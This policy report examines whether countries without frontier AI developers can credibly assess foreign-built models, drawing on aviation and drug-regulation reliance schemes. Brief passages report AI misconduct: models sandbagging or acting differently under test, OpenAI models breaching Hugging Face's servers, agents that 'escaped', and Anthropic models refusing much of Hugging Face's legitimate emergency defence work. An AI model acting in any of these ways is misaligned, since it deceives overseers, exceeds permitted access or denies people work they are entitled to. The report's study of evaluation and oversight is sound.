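# Can countries without frontier AI labs credibly assess models built elsewhere?

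## What is being assessed, and by whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on frontier models, which also increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and nearly every other country uses them. A government outside those two has to decide how far to trust software that its hospitals may come to depend on and that could help a criminal break into a power grid. The people who know the software best work for a company abroad. The government can try to judge the model itself or rely on the judgement of the company's home government.

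In this report, the developer is the company that trains a model and controls access to it. Its home state is the country where it is based, and the home regulator is whichever public body there reviews its models. An importing state is a country whose people and institutions use a model built elsewhere. A country's role depends on the model. The United States, for example, is the home state for OpenAI's models and an importing state for those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

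### Where frontier models come from

Nobody has settled exactly where the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, includes any general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the state of the art across a broad set of standard tests. California's 2025 law instead sets a threshold for computation. It covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in later modifications, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

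The two methods can give very different results. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training it took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 4 percent of California's threshold. Yet the model scored 145 on Epoch's index of general capability, level with a model OpenAI had released less than seven months earlier, so it was well within a year of the frontier. The capability definition is more useful here because an importing state cares about what a model can do.

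On the same index, the top-scoring model was always American from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. The gap seems to have narrowed since. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, as having nearly erased the American lead in July, though its evidence was a set of front-end coding tests, which cover only one skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills and found that two recent Chinese open models did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

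Other countries build far fewer leading models than these two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". Money and hardware explain much of this gap. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Talent is scarce too. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, notes that the United States and China have a large share of the top researchers, computing power and investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can on its own match either country's AI capabilities.

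The United Kingdom and the European Union come closest to being exceptions, and much of the evidence on foreign testing concerns them. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Epoch's data list Gemini under both countries. Britain therefore has no frontier developer under purely British control, but it does have frontier researchers nearby, and CEPA, a Washington policy institute, says AISI has hired some of them.

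The EU has Mistral, which a former DeepMind researcher and two former Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023. In October 2026 Mistral previewed its Large 4 model. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that it was the best model from outside the United States and China but scored below open models from four Chinese companies. Mistral then trained it for three more weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that by the company's own figures the finished version got 41 percent on a test of coding agents, level with a leading Chinese open model, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 got 60.9 percent. Large 4 may well count as a frontier model on a one-year definition, but European regulators who want to know about the strongest systems still have to look abroad. A smaller state,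 with no developer at home and few former lab staff to hire, probably can't do much better than British and European testers do.

### How a model crosses a border

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models however they reach the market. A recital in *AI Act Documents* mentions software libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies. An importing state can group these into three routes.

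Developers provide most of the strongest models as a remote service. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, stay in the developer's data centres. A user abroad sends text through an app or a programming interface and gets an answer back. The developer, or the developer's government, can end this access at any time. Winter-Levy recounts that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company announced it was extending Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. A developer can also change a model without changing its name, so, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

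A model can also come inside a product, such as an office program or a hospital's record system. The company that makes the product picks the model and adds its own instructions and tools, and the people who use the product may not know which model it uses. A regulator can test the product as a whole, but some of its faults come from the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

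The remaining route is to download an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, run on their own machines and modify. Pierre Stock, a vice president at Mistral, told Nolan that once a model's weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". Stock has a commercial interest in open models, but he is right, because the copies are already on other people's computers. This also means that if testers find a serious fault a month after release, nobody can recall the copies, and a user who dislikes the safeguards can try to train them away. Adoption can also be very quick. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai during the emergency.

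Aircraft offer a comparison for AI models built elsewhere. The 1944 Chicago Convention requires every aircraft on an international flight to carry nationality and registration marks, a rule set out in *Article 20 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation* from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The country that registers the aircraft must issue or validate a certificate that it is fit to fly. The convention's text, published by the United Nations, also allows a country to order an aircraft that enters restricted airspace to land at an airport the country chooses. By the time an airline imports a jet, the state of design (the country with authority over the designer) has approved the type, but the importing government can still examine the jet itself and refuse it before its first flight.

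An imported machine can be inspected when it arrives, but none of the three routes for a model provides that opportunity. A remote service never enters the country. A model inside a product does, but nothing on the outside of the product shows that it is there. Downloaded weights come closest to an imported machine, but one copy can become a thousand overnight, and nobody has to register any of them.

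### What an assessment can cover

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Assessment is a broader term that also includes checking whether a company's claims about itself are true.

Dangerous capabilities get the most attention. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from before February 2025, prioritises testing whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons, hack, or act autonomously in ways that might limit human oversight. The testers ask a model banks of questions, and another model grades its responses against experts' answers. They also have the tested model try to break into a target computer and find a hidden "flag", and have specialists probe the model for days. The most laborious method compares how people perform with the model's help and how others perform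 with only ordinary tools such as internet search.

Safeguards are measures that keep users from reaching those capabilities, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers examine safeguards by attacking them. The results of capability and safeguard tests need to be read together, because a highly capable model with strong safeguards may pose less danger to the public than a weaker model with none.

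Assessments also cover the model's own tendencies, meaning how it behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. It may pursue a goal other than the one its user set, or perform well in one setting and badly in another. Tendencies are hard to test because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues expect models to become more likely to underperform deliberately on tests as they grow more capable.

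Assessments should also cover security against theft, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards on the developer's servers. They should cover the developer's procedures too, including who can stop a release, how the company treats internal warnings and what it does with unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public. An outsider with an ordinary account can learn something about a model's capabilities and safeguards by questioning it, but almost nothing about the developer's security or procedures.

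Even a thorough assessment has limits. In the same early paper, the AI Security Institute judged the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance and say the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

### How much the assessor can see

With black-box access, a tester can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect or modify the model's internals, for example by following the signals inside the network as it runs, or by training it further to see what it can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box level in between, where testers see some internals, such as the probability the model gave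 to each word it might have written.

Black-box access varies in how much it lets testers learn. A paying customer can query the model only with the developer's filters switched on and a cap on the number of requests. A developer can give testers much more informative black-box access, often before release, by providing a version that does not refuse requests and letting them read the model's written reasoning.

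Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from the information and time that testers also need. Information includes the training data, the design of the safeguards and the results of the company's own tests. Time ranges from none before release to more than twenty working days. The distinction is useful for open-weight models. Once the weights are released, every government has white-box access to the model and as much time as it wants, but the developer need not disclose how it trained or tested the model.

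### What makes an assessment credible

From here on, an assessment counts as credible if the assessor is independent of the developer, is competent, sees enough to find serious faults, and can act on what it finds. An assessor can meet each of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree.

The first three follow Brundage and colleagues fairly closely, except that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. The looser wording here allows for a home regulator, which may be independent of a company but belong to a government that wants the company to win. Whether that spoils its judgement is disputed, and a definition should not settle it in advance.

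The last condition applies because the assessor is a state. A private auditor can publish a report and leave the decision to others. A government that finds a serious fault but can neither get it fixed nor limit the model's use has not made its citizens safer. A government can act through legal power or persuasion, though persuasion works only while the developer is willing to listen. Developers have repaired faults that government testers reported to them before release.

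Three public bodies appear throughout this report. AISI, a research organisation inside the British government with more than 100 technical staff, tests frontier models but cannot compel a company to hand one over. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how a White House request put AISI's early access in doubt for 17 days in autumn 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American government's tests. The AI Office, within the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under those rules, developers of models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them, report incidents and protect them against intrusion (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Many countries with no frontier developer also take part. CEPA lists Kenya and Singapore among the founding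 members of an international network of such institutes.

There are roughly four positions on what an importing state should do. It could use the assessment made by the regulator in the developer's home country in place of its own, while remaining responsible for the decision. It could run its own assessment, on the ground that another country's government answers to other people. It could share the testing with other importing states, so that each needs only part of the staff and equipment. Or it could spend less effort on assessing the model and instead control where and for what purposes people may use it.

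## The case for relying on the developer's home regulator

Reliance, the practice of accepting another authority's assessment, is routine in aviation. Many countries have airlines but no aircraft industry, and they put foreign jets into service without reviewing the designs themselves. An importing state could likewise accept the home regulator's assessment of a frontier model.

### How aviation divides the work

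Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires each member country to recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registered an aircraft, provided that country's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum (FCDO, 1953). If Kenya registers a jet and certifies it as fit to fly, France must accept the certificate when the jet lands in Paris. But Article 33 does not oblige Kenya to accept the American or European approval of the jet's design. And if a certificate records that an aircraft falls short of an international standard, the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission.

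Trust in the design review is based on a different text, ICAO's *Annex 8* (2022), which sets broad airworthiness standards under the convention and leaves each country free to write its own detailed code or adopt another country's. Annex 8 gives the heaviest technical duties to the state of design. According to ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014), that state must issue a type certificate, its formal approval, for any design submitted since March 2004. Other countries can treat the certificate as satisfactory evidence that the design has been checked against the standards, that the type has gone through the required ground and flight tests, and that the reviewers know of no unsafe characteristics.

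After approval, the state of design must also tell other countries if it suspends or revokes the certificate, and send them the information they need to keep the aircraft safe. Sofema Online's *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production*, from an aviation training company, gives the example of airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or change something on every aircraft of a type. Countries that register the aircraft in turn collect reports of faults and pass them to the designer, so a crack found in one country can lead to inspections in another.

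Suppose a country with no aircraft industry wants to put a foreign airliner into service. Its rules should already provide for accepting the state of design's type certificate. The airline applies to register the jet, and once the country has registered it, the country informs the state of design so that it knows where to send safety information. The airline also applies for a certificate of airworthiness, and inspectors check the form against the supporting papers. They then establish the aircraft's exact configuration, starting from the approved design and adding every change the manufacturer made for this customer. They read the flight manual, the maintenance programme and the record of compliance with safety orders. Finally, they inspect the aircraft itself, checking the outside for damage, comparing the serial numbers on the parts with the records, and making sure that the emergency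 equipment is on board.

In these steps, the inspectors check only that the jet matches the type the state of design approved and that it is in good condition. ICAO neither expects nor encourages the importing country to repeat the in-depth design review, and it advises countries without the engineers for such work to accept the type certificate directly. Countries with more engineers often make a partial check of their own, called validation. Once the importing country has issued its certificate of airworthiness, Article 33 requires other members to recognise it, so one design review can support flights to almost anywhere in the world.

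An importing state that relied on an AI regulator abroad would still need to confirm that the model inside a hospital's software is the version the home regulator examined, with the same safeguards switched on. It would also need to report incidents back to that regulator. Checking the model is harder than checking a jet, whose parts carry serial numbers that an inspector can read.

### Who checks the regulators

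A country that accepts someone else's certificate needs a reason to trust the issuer. In aviation, part of that reason comes from ICAO, which has audited 187 countries since 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover a country's laws, its staff and their training, how it licenses and inspects companies, and whether it resolves the safety problems it finds. The score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the country is satisfactory. Questions about designing aircraft don't apply to a country that designs none, so relying on other countries for that doesn't lower its score.

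The average audit score at the end of 2024 was 68.67 percent. Airworthiness was the strongest of the eight areas, at 82.5 percent, and accident investigation was the weakest, at 56.1 percent. Countries do better at passing laws (78 percent) than at resolving safety problems (57 percent). Auditors can also raise a "significant safety concern" when they find an immediate danger. Nine of these remained open in six countries at the end of 2024 (ICAO, 2025). Russia, which designs its own airliners, was one of the six, though such a concern need not involve aircraft design.

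This is useful evidence about the regulator for an importing state, but a regulator with good laws and enough inspectors can still miss a fault in a particular aircraft design. Scores can also go out of date. Over ten years of repeat audits, ICAO recorded 50 cases in which a country's score rose and 39 in which it did not, with an average drop of about 15 points among those 39. Some countries postpone audits. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 activities under the programme and 7 postponements in 2025. In it, the official now in charge of the audits said there was a clear need to explore time limits on old results. Fatal accidents have fallen considerably since the audits began. ICAO gives the programme part of the credit, but aircraft technology improved over the same years, and ICAO's figures can't separate the two effects.

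### Why the home regulator is well placed

The home regulator is closest to the developer's staff and records. It can visit the offices, question the engineers and read files that never leave the premises. ICAO's standards require aviation law to give inspectors this kind of access to companies' facilities, staff and records. A developer might accept such visits from one government but would be much less willing to accept them from forty.

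The home regulator can also order the developer to produce documents, delay a release or repair a fault, if its legislature has given it the power, and domestic courts can enforce the order. An importing state can usually threaten only to restrict its own market, which is a weak threat if the market is small. When a developer repairs a remotely hosted model, users everywhere can get the repaired version, so a single order can protect people in countries that never assessed the model. All this assumes that the home regulator does its job, and whether the American government does so for AI is a separate question.

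The risk of leaks is another reason to keep the number of reviewers small. A thorough assessment may require access to a model's weights or produce a working method for bypassing its safeguards, and each additional team that holds such material could leak it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an advantage of leaving inspection to domestic regulators, because states with frontier labs would worry less about losing their technology than if an international body inspected the companies directly.

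Relying on the home regulator also avoids duplicated work, which matters because few people can test a frontier model well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looked at public information on 24 countries and found that most had reasonable institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report warns against reading these findings as a ranking, and they only partly support the case for reliance, since an importing state that cannot collect incident reports will also be a poor partner for the home regulator. Still, such a country would struggle to produce a useful second opinion, and trying might tie up the developer's safety staff with questions that another government had already asked.

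Medicines regulators have made reliance a formal practice. The World Health Organization's *Good Reliance Practices in the Regulation of Medical Products* (2021) defines it as giving significant weight to another authority's assessment when reaching one's own decision, and adds that the relying authority stays independent and accountable. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki et al., 2020) examined 107 applications to the European and American regulators and found that they reached the same decision on approval more than nine times in ten. When they differed, it was most often because they judged the drug's effectiveness differently. A third country could reasonably conclude that it would gain little by repeating the review. The agreement is limited evidence, though, because both regulators depend heavily on trials that the company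 ran and may both miss problems that the company missed. Both also did full reviews, so the study cannot show how carefully either would have worked if it had expected the other to copy its decision.

### When a second review pays

The argument about waste can be put as a rough calculation. A second review is worth its cost when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the first review missed a serious fault, and q is the chance that, if it did, the second review finds the fault and the country can act on it. L is the loss the country then avoids, and c is the expense of the second review plus any harm from delaying a useful product.

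As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the home regulator missed a serious fault in a model, and a 20 percent chance that a second review would find it in time to act. The fault would cost the importing country $1 billion, and the review costs $3 million. The expected benefit of the review is 0.02 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $4 million, so it is narrowly worth doing. If limited access to the model cuts the chance of finding the fault to 10 percent, the expected benefit falls to $2 million and the review is no longer worth its cost.

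Now take a smaller country that would lose only $100 million from the same fault. The review costs just as much, because testing a model takes the same staff and computers however many people use it. The expected benefit is $400,000. Even a perfect review, certain to catch the fault, would be worth only $2 million to this country. This is the most persuasive part of the case for reliance, and it applies to most of the world's states. (Ten such countries together would have $1 billion at stake, which is why some people prefer shared testing.)

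By the same calculation, each extra review that finds nothing makes the next one less valuable. For the larger country, if a first extra review finds nothing, the chance that a serious fault remains drops from 2 percent to about 1.6 percent, and a second review with the same odds of success would be worth about $3.2 million. If that also finds nothing, a third would be worth about $2.6 million, less than it costs. These figures assume that each team is equally likely to find a fault that earlier teams missed. Teams that run similar tests on similar evidence will tend to miss the same things, and then the value falls faster.

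The formula treats p as fixed, but a home regulator may take more care if it expects foreign regulators to check its work than if it knows nobody will. A second review could therefore be useful even when it finds nothing. This effect is hard to measure, and it weakens the case for all countries relying on the home regulator more than the case for any one small country doing so.

Nobody has good values for these quantities in AI, but later sections discuss evidence relevant to each. The records of the Boeing 737 MAX and of the American government's own testing bear on p. The experiments with limited access and the work of government testers bear on q and c. The options open to a country that learns of a problem with a model bear on q and L.

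### Certifying countries instead of companies

To rely on home regulators, importing states need to know which ones they can trust. Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization, modelled partly on ICAO, to assess them. Countries would first agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each would then write the standards into its own law and have its own regulator oversee its developers. The organisation would examine each country's system as a whole and decide whether to certify it. It would not license companies or test models routinely.

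Participating countries would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export the ingredients of AI, such as specialised chips, to such countries. The proposal also makes enforcing these bans a condition of certification. Enforcement of international rules usually fails because each government would rather leave it to the others. Here, a government that didn't enforce the bans would risk losing its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing them only by acting together.

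Poorer countries could take part at low cost, and the organisation could offer to monitor companies for any state that lacked the staff. The board would include states without frontier developers, so importers would have some say in the standards. An importing state could then rely on a regulator that an outside body had examined, which is better than relying on the regulator's reputation.

The threat is least effective against the countries that matter most. Losing access to foreign AI markets would frighten a small state, but a country that banned every product made with American AI would badly damage itself, and Washington would know it. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the ban, since nothing about a finished car shows which model helped design it. Trager and colleagues accept that the system needs broad agreement on minimum standards to work, and suggest that a smaller group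 of countries might start and let others join. But a small group without the United States or China would be certifying regulators that oversee few frontier models.

### Who is asking for this

Some of the pressure for fewer separate reviews comes from companies. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking the state to treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI was asking one authority to accept a developer's commitments to another, though the request concerned an American state and not an importing country. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), which Google's charitable arm funded, makes a milder and more general case. It argues that AI rules have multiplied until companies working across borders can't tell which ones apply to them,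 and that governments should make their rules overlap and agree. Consistent rules would make it easier to accept another country's tests, but a government can support consistent rules and still insist on running the tests itself.

A developer gains from having fewer examiners, so its arguments for that deserve close scrutiny. But if the calculation above is roughly right, importing states have their own reason to want fewer examiners.

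### When a regulator is too close to its industry

The home regulator's main advantage is its closeness to the developer, but this is also the most serious objection to trusting it. Officials who work with the same engineers for years may come to share their assumptions, and some will hope to work for the company later. Their government may see the developer as a source of jobs, tax and military strength, and may not want to hear that the developer's best model is unsafe. The obvious case for testing this concern is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after American regulators had certified the type.

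Aviation regulators have long known about the problem and have rules to contain it. ICAO's standards require countries to give safety staff guidance on avoiding actual or perceived conflicts of interest. Where a government owns an airline, ICAO advises it to separate the regulator from the airline and to treat the airline like a private company. ICAO also calls for independent accident investigations, which can expose failings in both the regulator and the industry. Governments could adopt all of these measures for AI, and an outside body such as the one Trager and colleagues propose could check that they had.

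A defender of reliance can also point out that the importing country's regulator has its own interests. It may want to protect a local competitor, or to please a health minister who has already promised hospitals the new software. Its staff may be just as eager as the home regulator's staff to get a job at the developer. A second review by a regulator with different loyalties is useful, but that regulator is not necessarily more honest than the first.

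These replies deal fairly well with individual officials and state-owned companies, but less well with a government that wants its national industry to win. Under conflict-of-interest guidance, an inspector should not accept favours, but that doesn't help when the pressure comes from the inspector's own minister. An ICAO Assembly paper warns that political and economic measures can affect aircraft safety even under the existing rules, and it asks states to respect the state of design's responsibility for safety information. The same pressure could be stronger in AI, where governments regard the leading models as strategic assets. In the calculation, this pressure raises p, especially for the faults that would be most embarrassing to admit. An importing state can reduce the danger by asking for the home regulator's full findings as well as its verdict, and by keeping the legal power to stop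 relying on it. The importing state would still need some technical staff to read those findings critically, although reliance was supposed to make them unnecessary.

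## The case for each importing country checking for itself

Supporters of independent checking want an importing state to run its own tests as well as read the home regulator's findings. Their argument starts from who gets hurt if the home regulator is wrong, and it doesn't depend on the importing state having better testers.

### Who answers for the harm

If a model gives dangerous medical advice in Nairobi, or helps someone disable a pumping station outside Lisbon, the victims will ask their own government why it let the model in. Pointing to American approval is a poor answer, because Kenyan and Portuguese voters can't remove an American official. ICAO's aviation rules likewise make the country that registers an aircraft responsible for its safety, even if another country approved the design, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained to its staff in *Order 8110.52* (2005,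 since replaced). The EU's AI Act similarly gives a California developer that sells in Europe the same duties as one in Paris.

A home regulator also has little reason to test whether a model that refuses to explain a poison in English does the same in Amharic, or how an agent behaves inside a record system that only Danish hospitals use. Even an honest and careful regulator can miss such faults. Some threats are local too. A country in a territorial dispute with China may want to know whether a Chinese model slants its answers about the dispute, and would be unlikely to rely on the Chinese regulator to find out.

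Australian officials made part of this case to a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026. According to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026), Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the country's cyberintelligence agency, said the agency was "learning largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations" about AI agents that behaved abnormally or escaped. The agency already had access to the most advanced models available. Bradshaw suggested that Australia could also force companies to let the government test new models early and propose safety improvements.

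The officials mainly wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to train models in Australia, partly to raise productivity and partly to gain "access and influence" over the companies. Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI and information officer, worried that someone abroad could "have a bad day" and switch a model off. No safety test would settle that worry. Bradshaw's complaint is better evidence for independent checking. Australia is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, and if its cyber agency learns of incidents from the press, governments with weaker ties probably don't hear any sooner.

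Local knowledge can also make a second review worth its cost. The earlier calculation assumed that a small country would spend $3 million repeating the home regulator's general review. Suppose it instead spends $200,000 testing the model's safeguards in its own language, in which the home regulator never tested them. There might be a 10 percent chance that a serious fault remains there, and a 50 percent chance that native speakers would find it in time to act. If the fault would cost $20 million, the expected benefit of the test is 0.1 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $1 million, which is five times its cost. These figures are as hypothetical as the earlier ones, but they show how a narrow test can pay for itself in a country too small to justify a broad one.

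### How one authority validates another's certificate

Aviation regulators have worked out in detail how to check a foreign design without repeating the whole review. Two governments first sign a bilateral aviation safety agreement, and their regulators then agree on procedures for using each other's approvals. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out theirs in the *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. The current revision dates from 2023, and a June 2025 amendment dealt mostly with paperwork for parts and did not change the main validation steps.

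When an American manufacturer wants to sell a new airliner in Europe, it applies to EASA through the FAA, which checks the application and forwards it. The package lists the standards the FAA applied, the exemptions it granted, the special conditions it set, the issues its engineers formally raised during review, and any novel features. EASA therefore starts with a record of where the FAA found the design hard to approve. It has thirty working days to ask for anything missing.

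The next step is familiarisation, in which the manufacturer and the FAA brief EASA's specialists on the design and on how the manufacturer has shown, or plans to show, that it meets the rules. The specialists ask about the assumptions and limits of those methods, but they don't yet review test plans or watch tests. EASA's pilots typically fly a new type to get to know it and to catch late problems, but they are not supposed to repeat the FAA's tests.

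EASA then writes a work plan that sets out which areas it will examine and how deeply. It can choose an area only on certain grounds, such as new technology, a special condition or an entry on a published list. In all other areas it relies on the FAA, even to decide whether the aircraft meets European standards. EASA's managers must approve any expansion of the plan, and the FAA is expected to object if EASA goes beyond the agreed grounds.

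EASA can then set out each technical problem in a formal paper and work towards an answer with the FAA and the manufacturer. Its engineers must justify any request to read an underlying test report. The reason is usually that the issue is new to EASA and calls for judgement, or that a similar design has had an accident. Requests for data go through the FAA, so the manufacturer deals mainly with one regulator.

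American officials do most of the checking against European rules. When EASA has finished its validation, the FAA certifies in writing that the aircraft complies with European standards, and EASA issues its own certificate. In its 2005 order, the FAA told its staff not to use a validation to audit the other authority's competence.

Many approvals need much less work than this. The UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, distinguishes three main depths of review. With acceptance, which covers minor changes, repairs and equipment, the importing authority treats the foreign approval as valid, without requiring an application or issuing a certificate. With streamlined validation, typically for simpler designs and major changes, the authority checks that the paperwork is complete and issues a certificate without a technical investigation. The FAA and EASA allow each other fifteen working days to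 do this for a design change and twenty for a new type.

Technical validation covers the rest, including any new airliner. Between the FAA and EASA it is selective, as in the example above. The *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) between the FAA and China's CAAC also provide for a "full" technical validation, in which the importing authority evaluates for itself whether the product complies with the applicable standards. The authority learns from this where it can trust the other regulator, and then limits its review of later projects to the areas where it still has doubts.

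### Deciding where to look

An authority that examines only part of a design needs a good way to choose that part. The FAA's *Transport Airplanes* page links to three kinds of list that help with this choice.

Lists of significant standards differences cover rules where the importing country asks for more. A difference is significant if meeting the importer's rule would require a change to the design or the manual, an extra demonstration, or a limit on how airlines fly the aircraft. The FAA gave an example of differing standards in 2005. One of its bird-strike rules required an aircraft to cope with an eight-pound bird, while the European rule used a four-pound bird. A European certificate alone therefore could not show that an aircraft met the American standard.

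Safety emphasis items are subjects the importing authority wants to look at in every product of a certain class. An item can qualify because one authority has little experience with a new standard, because the two authorities interpret a standard differently, because data indicate a high risk, or because the subject is linked to a known safety problem. The FAA's May 2025 list for European airliners includes lithium batteries, emergency evacuation, and electronic flight controls, for which the FAA considers existing rules and guidance inadequate. It also includes large glass installations in the cabin, for which EASA accepts some flying glass particles in impact tests and the FAA accepts none. A separate part of the list covers subjects on which the FAA has its own method but trusts EASA to apply it, and these don't trigger a technical validation.

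The FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) lists the areas in which the FAA, judging by the Chinese regulator's experience, was not yet ready to rely on it. For small aircraft, these included fly-by-wire controls and safety analysis of complex systems, and for airliners, whole chapters of the American rulebook. For engines, propellers and helicopters, the FAA planned to do a full technical validation of the first Chinese application and then list any areas that still needed work. An AI tester could take the same approach to an unfamiliar developer or home regulator, examining the first model broadly and later ones more narrowly.

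The lists don't remove the need for judgement. They supply only three of the fifteen criteria that set the depth of review between the American and Chinese regulators, and the FAA (2018) acknowledged that the others are subjective to varying degrees. But an authority doesn't have to write every list from scratch. Britain's regulator uses EASA's list for large aeroplanes with its own amendments, according to UK CAA's *Safety Emphasis Items (SEI)*. Some countries do even less. In 2005, the FAA reported that Australia issued no type certificate of its own for designs with American or European approval. Australian officials studied the design so that they could oversee the aircraft once it was registered there.

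The importing authority can also check approvals afterwards. Every year, the FAA and EASA each audit a sample of the approvals they accepted without review. They use the results in training and to revise the lists. An authority can use the results to question an approval already issued only if it finds an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules.

A weakness of this system is that the certifying authority decides whether a design change is simple or needs a technical validation. The importing authority must accept that decision even if it has doubts, which it can raise only in a later audit. If the certifying authority fails to see that a change matters, the importing authority may never look at it. The lists are also limited, because they include only dangers that people have thought of.

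Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, spoke to a European Parliament committee in September 2019, while EASA was conducting its own review of the 737 MAX. *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship*, from the aviation news service AIN, reports that he said an agency of 800 people could not dissect every software analysis from companies such as Airbus, Safran and Rolls-Royce. He still insisted that "everything that is safety-critical has to be seen and validated by us". The companies he named were all European, so EASA had to be selective even as a home regulator, with the most legal power and the best access. An importing authority will have to be at least as selective.

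Ky's rule is harder to apply to a model. Aircraft engineers can work out which failures would bring an aircraft down and give the software involved extra scrutiny, but nobody can reliably identify the part of a model's weights that would help a poisoner and examine only that part. An AI tester has to decide what to examine by asking which tasks people in the country will give the model and which mistakes in those tasks would be deadly or impossible to undo.

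### Three weeks with a new model

Suppose a foreign developer offers a country of eight million people three weeks with a new model before release. The country has six testers, who have 90 working days between them. They get black-box access with the developer's filters switched on, and the developer's long report on the model and the tests it ran. The regulator in the developer's country has tested the model for biological and hacking risks and shared its findings. The importing country has its own language, and its hospitals plan to use the model to summarise patient records and draft letters.

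They might divide the developer's claims like this:

| Developer's claim | What the authority does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The training data and design are as described | Accepts on paper | An account shows almost nothing about them |
| The weights are well protected against theft | Accepts on paper, marked "unverified" | Only an inspector on the premises could check |
| The model gives little help to someone making a biological weapon | Accepts on paper, after questions about the method | A proper trial takes too long, and the home regulator has tested for this |
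| The model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests in English | Reproduces | The test is cheap and the result is easy to compare |
| Summaries of documents rarely contain invented facts | Reproduces on a sample | Hospitals will depend on it |
| The safeguards work in more than fifty languages | Tests afresh in the national language | The developer gives only an average |
| Agents ignore instructions hidden in documents | Tests afresh in a copy of the hospital system | Nobody abroad has tested that system |

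The authority accepts some claims on better grounds than others. It has good reason to rely on the home regulator about biological weapons, because an epidemic would also threaten the developer's country and so the two governments want much the same thing. But it accepts the claim about theft only because it cannot test it. In aviation, acceptance means a competent regulator has approved the item. The AI authority should therefore say in its decision which claims another regulator has checked and which ones nobody outside the company has checked.

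Reproducing a claim means running the developer's test again under the same conditions. To check the English refusals, the testers might send 400 of the developer's own test requests. If the model refuses 98 percent of them, about 8 should get through, and chance alone would seldom push the number above 14. If 20 got through, the testers would ask whether they had been given a different version, whether the settings differed, or whether the developer's report was wrong. Any of these answers would affect how much they could rely on the claims they can't test.

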